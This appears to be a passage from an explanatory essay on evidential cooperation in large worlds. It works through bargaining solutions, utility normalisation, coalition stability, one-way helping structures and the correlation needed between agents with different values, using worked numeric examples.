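For an agent who cares about average welfare, cooperators creating many people with a welfare of 6 is a benefit if the average elsewhere is 4 and a harm if it is 8. Such an agent also needs to know how likely each overall outcome is, so the simple condition for gains no longer applies.

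Treating an agent's values as linear is a good approximation for its own small contribution, but it can be a poor one for all the acts that its choice is evidence for. Suppose an agent values the square root of the total number of paperclips, and there are a million. One more paperclip is worth about 0.0005, and a thousand more are worth almost exactly a thousand times that. But the argument for cooperation depends on what the agent's choice indicates about a great many others. If joining a deal means expecting 4 million paperclips instead of 1 million, the gain is 1,000, but valuing each extra paperclip at 0.0005 would give 1,500.

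The Nash equilibrium also stops being trivial, because the best action by one's own values can depend on what others are doing. A civilisation might want at least one complete library to exist somewhere. If it is confident that others have built one, a second would add nothing by its values, so it could spend its resources on something else. But if every such civilisation reasons this way, there may be no library.

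Coordination becomes harder for the same reason. Sometimes several combinations of actions produce the same good outcome, and players who can't communicate may choose their parts from different combinations. Treutlein proves that with additive values the result is still efficient, meaning no other outcome is better for some players and worse for none, though one side may do badly. Without additive values, the result can be inefficient. For example, two civilisations that want one telescope and one microscope between them could end up with two telescopes.

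The theorem about dependency equilibria still holds when agents' values aren't additive, because its proof doesn't depend on adding up separate contributions. If a plan is at least as good for every type as a Nash equilibrium, there are still beliefs that support it. But agents with non-additive values would need to know much more about the rest of the universe to tell which plans meet this condition.

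## How should the gains be divided between unequal parties?

Any *k* between 2 and 3 benefits both the clippers and the staplers, but Alice wants it close to 3 and Bob wants it close to 2. They can't negotiate, so each has to pick terms and hope that the others pick the same ones. This is easier for agents in identical positions, because the obvious terms treat them alike. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) points out that different principles of fairness all lead to the same outcome in symmetric bargaining problems. In asymmetric problems, they rule out some clearly unreasonable outcomes, but reasonable principles can still lead to different outcomes.

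Disagreement about terms can prevent mutually beneficial cooperation even if everyone wants to cooperate. Alice's decision to cooperate on one set of terms is weaker evidence about what staplers will do if they would choose another set. If disagreement lowered each side's influence on the other from 0.1 to 0.08, no terms would benefit both.

### Three people and six cakes

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players, here called Ed, Fay and Gus, who own six cakes between them. Each cares only about the cake they eat themselves.

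- Ed has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry.
- Fay has three vanilla cakes, and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla.
- Gus has one strawberry cake, and likes both flavours equally.

The agents know one another's tastes and holdings, and they reason in very similar ways. Each can send any amount of cake to the others, but they can't communicate and must send their cake before they receive any. According to causal decision theory (CDT), they should all keep what they have.

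The table compares this with three possible exchanges. The numbers in brackets are each player's utility. A player gets a utility of 1 from a whole cake of the flavour they like less, and Gus gets 1 from a whole cake of either flavour.

| | Ed | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No exchange** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (3) | 3 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry (1) |
| **Plan A** | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (5) | 1 strawberry (4) | 2 vanilla (2) |
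| **Plan B** | 2 vanilla (4) | 2 strawberry (8) | 2 vanilla (2) |
| **Plan C** | 3 vanilla (6) | 1 strawberry (4) | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (2) |

All three plans are better for everyone than no exchange. Plan A, which is Oesterheld's, is inefficient because Ed could swap his strawberry cake for one of Gus's vanilla cakes. That would turn it into plan C, which is better for Ed and no worse for the others. Plans B and C are both efficient, but Fay prefers B and Ed prefers C.

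Suppose Ed follows plan B and sends his strawberry cake to Fay. Fay follows plan C and sends Gus only one vanilla cake, because she expects Ed's strawberry cake to go to Gus. Gus sends his own cake to Fay, as both plans require. He started with one cake and ends up with one, so he gains nothing from cooperating.

### One weighted sum for everybody

One proposal is that everyone should maximize the same compromise utility function,

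U = w_1 × u_1 + w_2 × u_2 + … + w_n × u_n,

where u_i is the utility function of party *i* and w_i is its weight. John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for this form in 1955. If everyone likes one prospect at least as much as another, a compromise should rank it at least as high. Any compromise function that meets this condition must be a weighted sum.

The parties must also use the same weights for the outcome to be efficient. Suppose one agent could produce 2 more units for Bob's values by giving up 1 unit for Alice's, while another agent could exchange the two at a rate of 1 to 1. If the first agent does this and the second moves 1.5 units from Bob's values to Alice's, both Alice and Bob gain half a unit. Such improvements remain possible until everyone's rate of exchange is the same. Agents who maximize sums with different weights stop at different rates, so they miss some of the possible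 gains. Treutlein proves this for additive values when the trade-offs each agent faces form a smooth curve.

An agent therefore can't favour its own values slightly and still expect the full benefit. In a version of an example from Oesterheld, two agents in mirror-image positions can each take 10 units or give the other 11. If both give their own values 20% more weight, both take the 10, although each could have had 11.

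Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows one party to have all the weight. In the cake example, no weights reliably benefit everyone. With equal weights, both strawberry cakes go to Fay and all four vanilla cakes go to Ed, so Gus gets nothing. Other weights change who gets each flavour, but with two flavours and three players, someone is always left out unless there is a tie. Weights of 1/2 for Ed, 1/4 for Fay and 1 for Gus produce ties, but plans B and C then have the same total, so the players still don't know which one to follow.

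The same thing happens with paperclips and staples. Suppose the two groups are equally large and every agent has $600. If a staple counts for more than a sixth of a paperclip but less than a whole one, the sum is highest when clippers make only staples and staplers make only paperclips. Each clipper then gives up 100 paperclips and each stapler gives up 100 staples, so *k* is 1 and Alice expects to lose. If a staple counts for exactly a sixth of a paperclip, the staplers should still make only paperclips, but the sum is the same however many staples the clippers make. All the efficient deals with *k* between 2 and 3 correspond to this one weighting. But with smoothly diminishing returns, different efficient deals have different weights, so choosing the weights also chooses the deal.

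### Putting utilities on a common scale

Utility functions have no natural scale, so we need to choose a common one before we can give everyone equal weight. If we multiply all of Fay's utilities by 100, they still describe the same preferences, but she counts for 100 times as much in the sum of everyone's utilities.

Range normalisation sets each party's worst possible outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Oesterheld objects that this can leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal. If a millionaire and a beggar count equally, the millionaire has to spend half her money on what the beggar wants and gets very little in return, so she has no reason to take part.

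Range normalisation can also favour one party over another with equal resources. Suppose one agent cares almost only about a particular state of the world that is hardly ever attainable. Another agent divides all outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect which of the two it gets. A typical decision changes the first agent's utility by only a small fraction of its range, so the compromise nearly always favours the second agent. An agent who adopts range normalisation because it expects to gain can't take its own choice as evidence that agents who expect to lose will adopt it too.

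Variance normalisation instead divides each agent's utilities by how much they typically vary, so the agent with the rare dream gets more weight when a chance to fulfil it comes up. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord showed in 2020 that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, this gives every voter the same chance of changing the result.

Treutlein gives an example where this also fails. Player 1 can give up 1 unit to provide 3 units to player 2. Player 2 has two options and would choose the one that is better for both players anyway, so player 2 has nothing to offer in return. The two players' utilities have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so normalising doesn't change their relative scale. The sum of their utilities is highest if player 1 gives up the unit, which leaves player 1 worse off than with no compromise. Treutlein therefore thinks agents should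 choose an outcome directly and derive the weights from it, if they need weights at all.

### Equal gains

Oesterheld suggests requiring that everyone expect to gain the same amount from the compromise, so that it is equally attractive to all. The $2.33 transfer in the game with Alice and Bob followed this principle.

Equal gains still require a common unit, but choosing the wrong one does less harm because both sides always gain something, and the unit affects only who gains more. If a paperclip counts the same as a staple, Alice and Bob expect equal gains when *k* is about 2.67. If a paperclip counts the same as ten staples, they expect equal gains when *k* is about 2.17.

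The baseline for measuring the gains is less clear. Oesterheld considers three possibilities: a world where nobody compromises, the outcome the agent should expect under its decision theory if it defects, and a compromise among everybody else that ignores the agent's values. On EDT, the second has to include the evidence that others would defect too, and Oesterheld notes that this baseline is difficult to calculate.

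Equal gains may also be unfair to values that many agents hold or that have powerful supporters. If other agents with the same values have already joined, an additional agent may not increase what those values receive, and so may have little reason to take part. Oesterheld thinks gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes. One possible model is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much each participant adds over all the orders in which they could join.

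### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains,

(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × … × (u_n − d_n),

among the outcomes where nobody loses. Here, d_i is what party *i* gets at the disagreement point, which is the outcome that would follow if the parties reached no compromise. If a party multiplies its utilities by 100, the product is 100 times larger for every outcome, so the best outcome remains the same. The solution therefore doesn't require a common unit.

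We can apply this to the clippers and staplers by counting as gains what each side expects from its own decision to join. Suppose again that everyone has $600 and that the groups are equally large. An efficient deal requires each stapler to make 100 paperclips. If each clipper gives up *a* paperclips to make staples, then for each agent in a group, Alice expects to gain 0.1 × 100 − 0.2*a* paperclips and Bob expects to gain 0.6*a* − 0.2 × 100 staples. The product

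(10 − 0.2*a*) × (0.6*a* − 20)

is largest when *a* is about 41.7, which makes *k* equal to 2.4.

The method also works for the cakes. Ed gets 2.42 vanilla cakes, Fay gets 1.67 strawberry cakes, and Gus gets the remaining 0.33 strawberry and 1.58 vanilla. By their own tastes, each gains the equivalent of 11/12 of a cake in their favourite flavour. There is more than one way to reach this division. Ed could send his whole strawberry cake to Fay while Gus keeps a third of his, or Ed could send a third of his to Gus and the rest to Fay while Gus sends his whole cake to Fay. If Ed follows the second plan and Gus the first, Fay gets only 1.33 strawberry cakes. Treutlein expects such ambiguity to be rare, because it requires two agents to have exactly the same fixed rate of exchange.

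Nash showed that, for two parties, his solution is the only rule that meets four conditions. It is efficient, it doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, it treats parties in symmetrical positions alike, and its outcome stays the same if other options are removed. Models of haggling also support it. If two parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small chance that talks break down, they settle on terms close to the Nash solution.

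Treutlein argues that these properties could make the Nash solution a Schelling point, an outcome that people who can't communicate both choose because it stands out. Other civilisations might well discover something as simple as maximizing a product. Treutlein also notes that searches for the Nash solution turn up more than ten times as many papers as searches for its main rival, though the Nash solution was published first and Nash is the more famous name. This is weak evidence about what distant agents would find natural, since humans wrote all the papers.

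Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative to the Nash solution in 1975. It gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could have gained. Treutlein thinks this gives the wrong result when several parties share the same values. Suppose three players can divide 1 unit of gains, and two of them have identical values. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution splits the unit equally between the shared values and the third player's values. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared values, as if each player had received a third.

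Many agents in a large universe may share a type, and some types are more common than others. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended the Nash solution to bargaining between parties who don't know each other's types. They raised each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability, then multiplied the results. A type with a probability of 3/4 then counts three times as much as one with a probability of 1/4. An advantage of this method is that splitting a type into two identical halves with different names doesn't change the result.

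In one of Treutlein's examples, everyone agrees that one type has a probability of 3/4 and the other 1/4. Resources have the square-root returns described earlier. If everyone serves only their own values, the payoffs are 0.75 for the common type and 0.25 for the rare one. The weighted Nash solution raises them to about 0.92 and 0.39. Under it, every player of either type spends about 85% of its resources on the common type's values and 15% on the rare type's. Without the weights, the payoffs would be about 0.88 and 0.48, so the rare type would gain considerably more than the common one.

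To use these weights, both sides must agree on how common each type is. If each side thinks its own type is more common, they will calculate different solutions even with the same formula.

### Deciding before knowing one's position

The fairest division can also depend on when the parties choose it. Oesterheld describes two agents who will each receive controls for a distant cake machine tomorrow. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. The machine makes only one flavour, but the agents don't yet know which. Each will choose between a button that sends cake to themselves and one that sends 20% more cake to the other agent.

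Suppose both flavours are equally likely and the first button delivers one cake. If a cake of the less preferred flavour is worth 1, each policy gives an agent the following expected utility:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Both send cake to themselves | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavour | 2.2 |

Today, both agents would choose the last policy. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the agent who prefers strawberry will get no cake and would be better off breaking the agreement. An updateless agent keeps the agreement anyway, because it uses the weights it would have chosen before learning its position.

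Oesterheld doubts that weights would change much in practice, because nobody knows enough about the rest of the universe to tell whether a compromise is bad for them overall. CLR is more sceptical, because even people who have hardly thought about the subject probably have a rough idea of whether such a commitment would favour their values. Someone who commits because they expect to be on the winning side has no reason to think those who expect to lose will do the same. For updateless weights to work, agents must be able to imagine a time when they had no such expectations, and must agree on when that was.

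### Simple rules

All these proposals require information that nobody has. According to CLR, an ideal reasoner would need to work out the values of everyone who might cooperate, what would best promote each set of values in every situation, and which mistakes other agents are likely to make in the same calculation. CLR recommends that people use cooperation heuristics instead of trying to approximate this. One example is to help other value systems when you can do a lot for them while giving up little, and to avoid harming them for small gains.

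Such a rule is easy to follow and unlikely to go badly wrong, but it captures only part of the possible gains. It can also leave values that are hard to promote with nothing, because agents who look for projects that benefit many value systems may all choose the same popular ones. CLR therefore thinks that agents should also look for rare opportunities to help unusual values. Agents who hold those values need to do this too, because if they work only on popular projects, they have little reason to expect others to look for ways to help them.

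CLR's practical proposal covers only values that people on Earth hold, weighted by how many of their supporters take this kind of cooperation seriously and how influential those supporters are. Under the proposal, people should mostly do what they are better placed to do than others on Earth, but sometimes pick a less familiar value system at random and study what would promote it. Leaving out completely alien values sacrifices less than it might seem, because including them would bring in more cooperators but would also make each cooperator divide its attention among more values.

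Oesterheld adds that agents on opposite sides of an issue should stop working against each other if the two sides are about equally strong. Toby Ord has similarly suggested that charities campaigning for and against gun control could take the part of their spending that cancels out and give it to a cause they both support.

Applying these rules takes a lot of judgement, and an agent can easily interpret "little cost" in its own favour. CLR hopes honest mistakes will be as likely to help any given value system as to harm it, but admits it isn't obvious whether any gains would remain.

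### What happens without a deal?

The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point. So far, we have assumed that agents who don't reach a deal serve only their own values. In 1953, Nash considered parties who try to get a better deal by committing in advance to what they will do if talks fail. These commitments can include threats.

In an example from Treutlein, two players get 3 each if they both pursue their own interests. With this as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. But player 2 can threaten to do something that lowers player 1's payoff to −3 and its own to 2. If this threat sets the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives 2.5 to player 1 and 4.75 to player 2. Player 1 then gets less than the 3 it would get if both pursued their own interests. Even so, Treutlein proves that this outcome is a dependency equilibrium, so there are beliefs that would support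 it.

Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less between distant agents than in ordinary bargaining. Distant agents can't issue threats explicitly, they may be unable to commit to carrying them out, and refusing to give in to coercion seems rational. But distant agents don't really bargain either. If they choose their terms by imagining a negotiation, they might also imagine the threats made in it. Treutlein leaves the choice of disagreement point open.

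### Groups that do better alone

A bargaining model assumes there is no deal unless everyone accepts it, but in a large universe some agents could cooperate with one another and leave others out. An outcome is stable if no group can make all its members better off by leaving to cooperate among themselves. Game theorists call the set of stable outcomes the core.

The Nash solution can be unstable. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 can each produce 3 units for themselves, 2.5 each for players 1 and 2, or 2 each for all three players. Player 3 can produce 3 units for itself or 0.5 each for players 1 and 2. If everyone acts alone, they get 3 each. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67, so player 3 gains the most while doing nothing for the others. But players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by cooperating without player 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky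 solution has the same problem. The outcome in which players 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 gets 3 is stable.

Sometimes no outcome is stable if outsiders are sure to serve only their own values. Treutlein imagines two players whose separate projects each produce 5 units for themselves and 5 for player 3, who also produces 5 for itself. Without cooperation, the payoffs are 5, 5 and 15. If players 1 and 2 work on a joint project instead, they get 8 each, but player 3 gets only 5. A compromise gives the three players 6, 6 and 17, which is better for everyone than no cooperation. However, players 1 and 2 won't accept less than 8 each, player 3 won't accept less than 15, and no outcome provides both.

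Finnveden's button game with Ida, Jan and Kay is a simpler case. Ida and Jan can make $2 each at a cost of $2 to Kay, and any deal among all three that gives Ida and Jan that much leaves Kay with a loss.

In both examples, the player left out compares the deal with a world where nobody cooperates, but the other two would cooperate anyway. Treutlein therefore changes what a group should expect from outsiders. Outsiders may form their own groups and adopt any plan that is efficient for those groups' members, and the original group assumes they will choose the plan that is worst for it. This excludes threats, because outsiders never harm anyone just to put pressure on them. Treutlein proves that under this assumption, at least one outcome is always stable if values are additive.

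Player 3 can now count on only 5 units, so payoffs of 8, 8 and 5 are stable. Kay has to compare any deal with losing $2. If all three press their buttons and Ida and Jan each send Kay 75 cents, they make $2.25 each, she loses $1.50, and no group can do better by leaving.

Agents still need a way to choose a stable outcome. Treutlein suggests changing the disagreement point to what each player could get alone if outsiders behaved in this way. Some stable outcome is then at least as good for everyone as the disagreement point, but the Nash solution may not select it. In the example where everyone starts with 3 units, the new disagreement point is also 3 each, so the Nash solution is still unstable. In the button game, the new disagreement point is $0 for Ida and Jan and −$2 for Kay. If the players value dollars equally, the Nash solution gives Ida and Jan $1.67 each, and they would still prefer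 to leave Kay out and make $2 each. The Nash solution is guaranteed to be stable if the disagreement point is itself a stable outcome, but if there are several such points, the agents must all choose the same one without communicating.

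## Does it make sense to help agents who cannot help in return?

Suppose Alice could do a great deal for Bob's values, but Bob can do nothing for hers. Then g_A is 0, so G is too, and Alice has no reason to help Bob at any value of *k*. Adding a million agents on each side doesn't change this, because a million agents who can't help Alice do no more for her values than one does.

Oesterheld argues that Alice may still have a reason to help Bob if the universe contains other kinds of agents. Some of these may be able to help her although she can do nothing for them. They are in the same position toward her as she is toward Bob, so her helping Bob is evidence that they will help her. Drescher had already pointed out in *Good and Real* that cooperation between similar reasoners doesn't have to be mutual.

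### The argument in steps

One of Oesterheld's examples is about a man called Luca, who cares mainly about conscious experience and thinks that ordinary computation can't produce it. He also believes in a great many universes that run on nothing but computation. In his view nobody there is conscious, so nothing that happens there matters to him. But the inhabitants can reason about decisions much as he does, and they may well care about what happens in his universe. Luca has found cheap ways to promote their values here, and they can do nothing for him. Oesterheld thinks he should help them, for these reasons:

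1. Somewhere there are agents who could promote Luca's values, including some for whom he can do nothing.
2. Those agents face the same choice as Luca, which is whether to help someone who can't repay them.
3. They think about such choices in a similar way, so his decision is evidence about theirs.
4. If he helps, he should expect more of them to help him. If he refuses because he would get nothing back, he should expect more of them to refuse for the same reason.
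5. He should therefore help if the extra help he can expect is worth more to him than what he gives up.

In a large universe the first step is plausible. The second and third are easier to dispute, because Luca could describe his choice differently. He might refuse because he thinks the inhabitants of computed universes aren't conscious. Agents who could help Luca may have no such reason to refuse him. Oesterheld accepts that acting for a particular reason is no evidence of how agents who don't share that reason will act, so on this description Luca loses nothing by refusing.

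Oesterheld answers that anyone who looks for reasons to leave others out should expect others to do the same, and some of them will find reasons to leave him out. This is convincing if distant agents consider a question as abstract as "whom may I leave out?", but much less so if each considers only the particular case it faces.

### Three groups in a circle

In Oesterheld's donation circle, six players each choose between keeping $2 and sending $5 to the next player, so nobody can repay the player who helps them. If the game is repeated, ordinary self-interest can support cooperation, because each player can copy what the previous player did in the last round, and a defection then eventually comes back to the defector. However, one player who doesn't copy the defection stops it from getting back, and a longer circle has more players who might do this.

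Each correlated player gains by sending the $5 if their influence on the player behind them is above 0.4, whether the circle has six players or six thousand. This requires neither repeated play nor an unbroken link.

The same structure works for large groups. Suppose a third group, the "pinners", want as many drawing pins as possible, and each of the three groups has a million members. The clippers can make 6 staples for each paperclip they give up, the staplers can make 3 pins for each staple, and the pinners can make one paperclip for each pin. Nobody can make anything else for another group. As before, each agent has an influence of 0.2 on members of its own group and 0.1 on everyone else. The table shows one possible deal, with what a member of each group expects from its own decision to join:

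| | Each member gives up | Each member makes | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clippers** | 1 paperclip | 6 staples | 250,000 paperclips | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| **Staplers** | 2 staples | 6 pins | 600,000 staples | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| **Pinners** | 2.5 pins | 2.5 paperclips | 600,000 pins | 500,000 | 100,000 |

If Alice joins, she expects 100,000 more pinners to join and make 2.5 paperclips each. She also expects 100,000 more staplers to join, but they make only pins, which are worth nothing to her.

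No two of these groups could trade without the third. If the pinners disappeared, the clippers could still help the staplers, but nobody would be left to make paperclips for the clippers. Alice's decision to join would then be evidence of 200,000 lost paperclips and no gain. The agents must therefore be in different positions as well as numerous, so that everyone who gives can receive from somebody.

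The same derivation as for two groups gives the general condition. With A for clippers, B for staplers and C for pinners, some deal is worthwhile for all three exactly when

(c_AC × c_BA × c_CB) / (c_AA × c_BB × c_CC) × (product of the three leverages) > 1.

Here the fraction is 1/8 and the leverages are 6, 3 and 1, so their product is 2.25. Each additional group would multiply this by one half and by another leverage, so a longer circle works just as well as long as the geometric mean of the leverages is more than 2.

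This condition includes only three of the six cross-group influences. Alice needs influence on the pinners, who help her, but her influence on the staplers, whom she helps, makes no difference. The staplers need influence on her, or they would have no reason to join. Alice paid Carol instead of Bob for the same reason in the earlier three-person game, and the FAQ *evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* (2024) makes the same point.

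This limits Oesterheld's suggestion that we benefit more from helping agents whose decisions are more strongly correlated with ours. Oesterheld derives it from a pair of agents who help each other, and leaves open whether it holds for more complicated structures. It doesn't hold in this form in a circle.

Treutlein's condition for gains doesn't require reciprocity either. When there are more than two types, the types that help a given type need not be the ones it helps.

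### When help flows only one way

In Oesterheld's donation ladder, the players are in a long list, and each can keep $2 or send $5 to the next player down. Help never gets back to the player who sent it, as it eventually would in a circle. The first player can't receive anything, and the last has nobody to send to. Even if the game were repeated, nobody would have a causal reason to cooperate, because no player can affect anyone further up.

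Suppose there are 100 players and none of them knows their position. Each has a 99% chance of having somebody above them. If a player's influence on that person is *c*, sending the money brings an expected 0.99 × *c* × $5, which is more than $2 if *c* is above about 0.404, almost the same threshold as in the circle. With only two players, that chance falls to 50%, and *c* would have to be above 0.8. So even two players may cooperate if neither knows which of them is able to give.

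Within a person's life, the present self can help the future self, who can't help in return. Someone who cared only about their present experience might still look after their future self, because doing so would be evidence that their past selves had looked after them.

In another version, each player can either keep $5 or give $2 each to at least three players further down the list. If everyone helps exactly three others, the average player in a long list receives about $6, so helping is worthwhile if influence is above about 0.83. If everyone helps thirty, influence only needs to be above about 0.08.

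Oesterheld thinks differences in power often produce hierarchies like these. In one story, you lead a civilisation that finds a much more primitive one, and your advisers want to destroy it and take its resources. Most civilisations hide, so nobody knows which is the most powerful. Sparing the weaker civilisation is then evidence that stronger ones would spare yours. If every civilisation advertised its strength instead, the strongest would learn it had nothing to fear from the others.

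### The agent whom nobody can help

Now suppose each player on the ladder knows their position. No. 1 knows that nobody will send her anything, so sending $5 would only cost her $2. No. 2 can work out that No. 1 will keep her money. His choice is therefore no evidence about hers, and he keeps his money too. No. 3 reasons the same way, and so on down to No. 100.

Player 1's refusal directly causes little of the loss. If she alone kept her money, the average payoff would fall only from $4.95 to $4.92. The rest of the loss comes from the other players' reasoning about what she will do.

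Oesterheld suggests that players far down the list might do better not to think the problem through. If No. 42 assumes that No. 41 will decide as he does, players with similar numbers will probably do the same and so keep cooperating. But a player who deliberately avoids the reasoning must already know roughly what its conclusion is.

No. 1 herself has no such way out, and having copies doesn't help. If clippers learned that no other group anywhere could make paperclips, Alice's joining a deal would be evidence that 200,000 other clippers were also giving up paperclips for nothing. An agent in this position that updates on what it knows has no reason of this kind to help anyone.

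An updateless No. 1 reaches a different answer, because she follows the policy she would have chosen before learning her number. For 100 players who all follow the same policy, the average payoffs are:

| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the money | $2.00 |
| Everyone sends it except No. 1 | $4.92 |
| Everyone sends it, including No. 1 | $4.95 |

Making an exception for No. 1 saves her $2 but costs No. 2 $5. Someone equally likely to be in any position would therefore choose the policy without the exception, and an updateless agent follows it even after learning that she is No. 1.

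Oesterheld compares No. 1's choice to a case where a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. No. 1 is in the position of someone who has already seen the coin land tails, when paying only loses $100.

One updateless player at the top would not restore cooperation among players who update. If No. 2 is certain that No. 1 will send the money, his own choice gives him no evidence about hers, just as it would give him none if he were certain she would keep it. He would take her $5 and keep his $2. Oesterheld claims that cooperation survives if all the players are updateless.

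The argument also assumes that No. 1 could have been somewhere else on the list. This is plausible for a civilisation that is the strongest only because it developed early, since it could have had the same values and been weak. It is less plausible when an agent's values are what make it hard to help. Oesterheld imagines civilisations that want only new mathematical knowledge and are better at mathematics than anyone else, so others can hardly add to what they know. With these values, they could never have expected much help. To commit themselves to helping others, they would have to choose as if they didn't know their own values. CLR's doubts about whether agents can imagine such a starting point apply especially to these civilisations.

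### Whom can an agent leave out?

Oesterheld allows agents one limit on whom they help, which is to exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate for this kind of reason at all. If every cooperator adopts this rule, none of them loses out, because they all still qualify for help.

Helping agents who cannot help in return can wipe out the gains from cooperation. Suppose each cooperator gives up 1 unit to produce 3 units of help, but two thirds of that help goes to values that no cooperator holds. Cooperators then receive only 1 unit for each unit they give up, so they gain nothing even if they all decide alike. If all the help went to cooperators' values, they would receive 3 units for each unit they give up.

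If everyone in the circle of clippers, staplers and pinners helped only those who could repay them, nobody would help anyone, and all three groups would lose.

Helping only agents who can help *somebody* is a harder case that falls between these two rules. Anyone deciding whether to adopt it can help someone, or they would have nothing to decide. The rule therefore seems as safe as leaving out those who don't cooperate, and the circle would survive it. If the clippers and staplers could help each other and the pinners could help nobody, the clippers and staplers would both do better without the pinners, much like the coalitions that leave out weak contributors.

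Oesterheld thinks any limit stricter than leaving out non-cooperators is risky, and the ladder shows how one could fail. If agents leave out those who can't help anyone, No. 99 doesn't help No. 100. But then No. 99 won't help anybody either, so No. 98 has no reason to treat her as eligible, and the same reasoning continues up the ladder. Agents may also misjudge who is able to contribute, so anyone who adopts the rule risks being wrongly left out by others. These risks depend on who can help whom, however, and the case for helping agents who can't repay *you* is considerably stronger than the case for helping agents who can't help anyone.

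Some agents could help if they knew more. Oesterheld imagines universes with such simple laws that their inhabitants see no reason to believe in other universes, and so cooperate only with one another. Oesterheld would include these inhabitants among those who receive help, since the helpers may themselves need help from agents they don't know about. CLR's proposal to cover only values found on Earth would probably leave the inhabitants out, but it requires less guesswork.

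### Free riders

An agent that refuses to cooperate may still benefit if other agents who share its values cooperate. In the original trade between clippers and staplers, Alice expects 450,000 of the million staplers not to join even if she does. Those 450,000 value the extra staples as much as the other staplers do, and Alice can't make staples that benefit only those who join.

But Bob can't expect to gain by becoming one of them. Declining at *k* = 2.4 saves him 2.4 staples, but he misses an expected net gain of 120,000 from joining. Like Dennis in the letter game, he can't assume that he is the only one to think of an exception. A stapler who follows CDT ignores what its choice is evidence for, so it declines, and nobody can punish it. Cooperators can avoid helping such agents only when no cooperator shares those agents' values.

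Pretending to cooperate doesn't help an agent either. In ordinary dealings, people can gain by appearing generous, and may gain nothing by helping in secret. Here nobody is watching, and an agent's only evidence about the others comes from what it actually does. If Alice does only half of her part in the three-group deal, and this is evidence that the others will do half of theirs, her expected gain falls from 50,000 paperclips to 25,000. According to the FAQ, a civilisation that makes only a superficial effort should likewise expect others like it to do the same, while one that sincerely tries but fails can still expect to benefit from those that succeed.

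## Are agents with different values correlated strongly enough?

An agent can expect help from agents with different values only if its own choice is evidence about theirs. In a large universe, the strength of this evidence matters only relative to the strength of the evidence about agents with the same values. Alice, a clipper, has an influence of 0.1 on each stapler and 0.2 on each of the other clippers, so her influence ratio is one half. If the real ratio for agents with different values is much lower than one half, few trades are worthwhile.

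### How high does the ratio have to be?

If both sides have the same ratio, *r*, the large-group condition becomes *r*² × G > 1. A deal therefore needs

*r* > 1/√G.

The clippers and staplers have a G of 6, so the ratio has to be above about 0.41. The table shows how quickly the required G rises as the ratio falls. The last column shows what this means for each side if both are equally good at helping.

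| Influence ratio | G has to exceed | Units of help per unit given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | more than 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | more than 2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | more than 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | more than 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | more than 1,000 |

Some trades are still possible at a ratio of 0.01. The agent in Oesterheld's example who cares only about suffering could give up 1 unit to provide 100 units to others. If the other side had an equally good opportunity, G would be 10,000, which is right at the limit. Agents with many opportunities could still use the few that are better than this. But a low ratio makes the gains small as well as rare. With the square-root returns described earlier, a ratio of 0.01 leaves each side only about 0.005% better off.

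The two sides may also have different ratios. The condition multiplies them, so Alice's high ratio can't fully make up for Bob's low one. If Alice's is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, G has to be above about 11, compared with 4 if both are 0.5.

### Why the ratio might be low

DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences either. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with everyone else. In that model, Alice's decision to join a deal would mostly be evidence that other clippers were giving up paperclips, and only weak evidence that staplers were making paperclips.

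The damage depends on how much more correlated they are. If agents have twice as much influence on their own side as on the other, the clippers and staplers can still trade. If they have three times as much, the ratio is one third and the trade fails.

Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, gives a reason to expect a low ratio. Buhler accepts that people should cooperate in this way in theory, but argues that it shouldn't change what they do in practice. (Buhler has since said that the post may not reflect Buhler's current views, and that another text by DiGiovanni makes the same case better.)

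According to Buhler, one agent's decision is evidence about another's only if the two have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. Agents who want very different things can share a decision theory, but Buhler thinks the other two conditions are very demanding. For example, the same fact might or might not change a person's mind depending on their mood or on who tells them.

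Buhler then imagines a woman who has just had lunch and plays a prisoner's dilemma against two opponents. One is herself before lunch, and the other is a randomly chosen stranger from elsewhere in the universe who accepts the argument for cooperation but has no common origin with her. Buhler expects readers to bet confidently that her choice is better evidence about her earlier self's choice than about the stranger's. Animals that look and behave alike are usually related, and Buhler thinks agents who decide alike will usually share genes, experiences or a design. But a shared origin also shapes what agents value, so the agents she is correlated with will either want roughly what she wants or have values she can hardly predict.

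Buhler concludes that people should keep pursuing their own values unless they find solid evidence about the values of the agents they are correlated with. Someone who guesses at those values is more likely to give something up for nothing than to gain from trade.

If moods and chance events make Alice's choice weaker evidence about everybody, her influence on clippers and her influence on staplers fall in the same proportion. The ratio between the two stays the same, and in a large enough universe so do the acceptable terms. The point about shared origins is more damaging, because it lowers her influence on staplers but not on clippers who share her origin.

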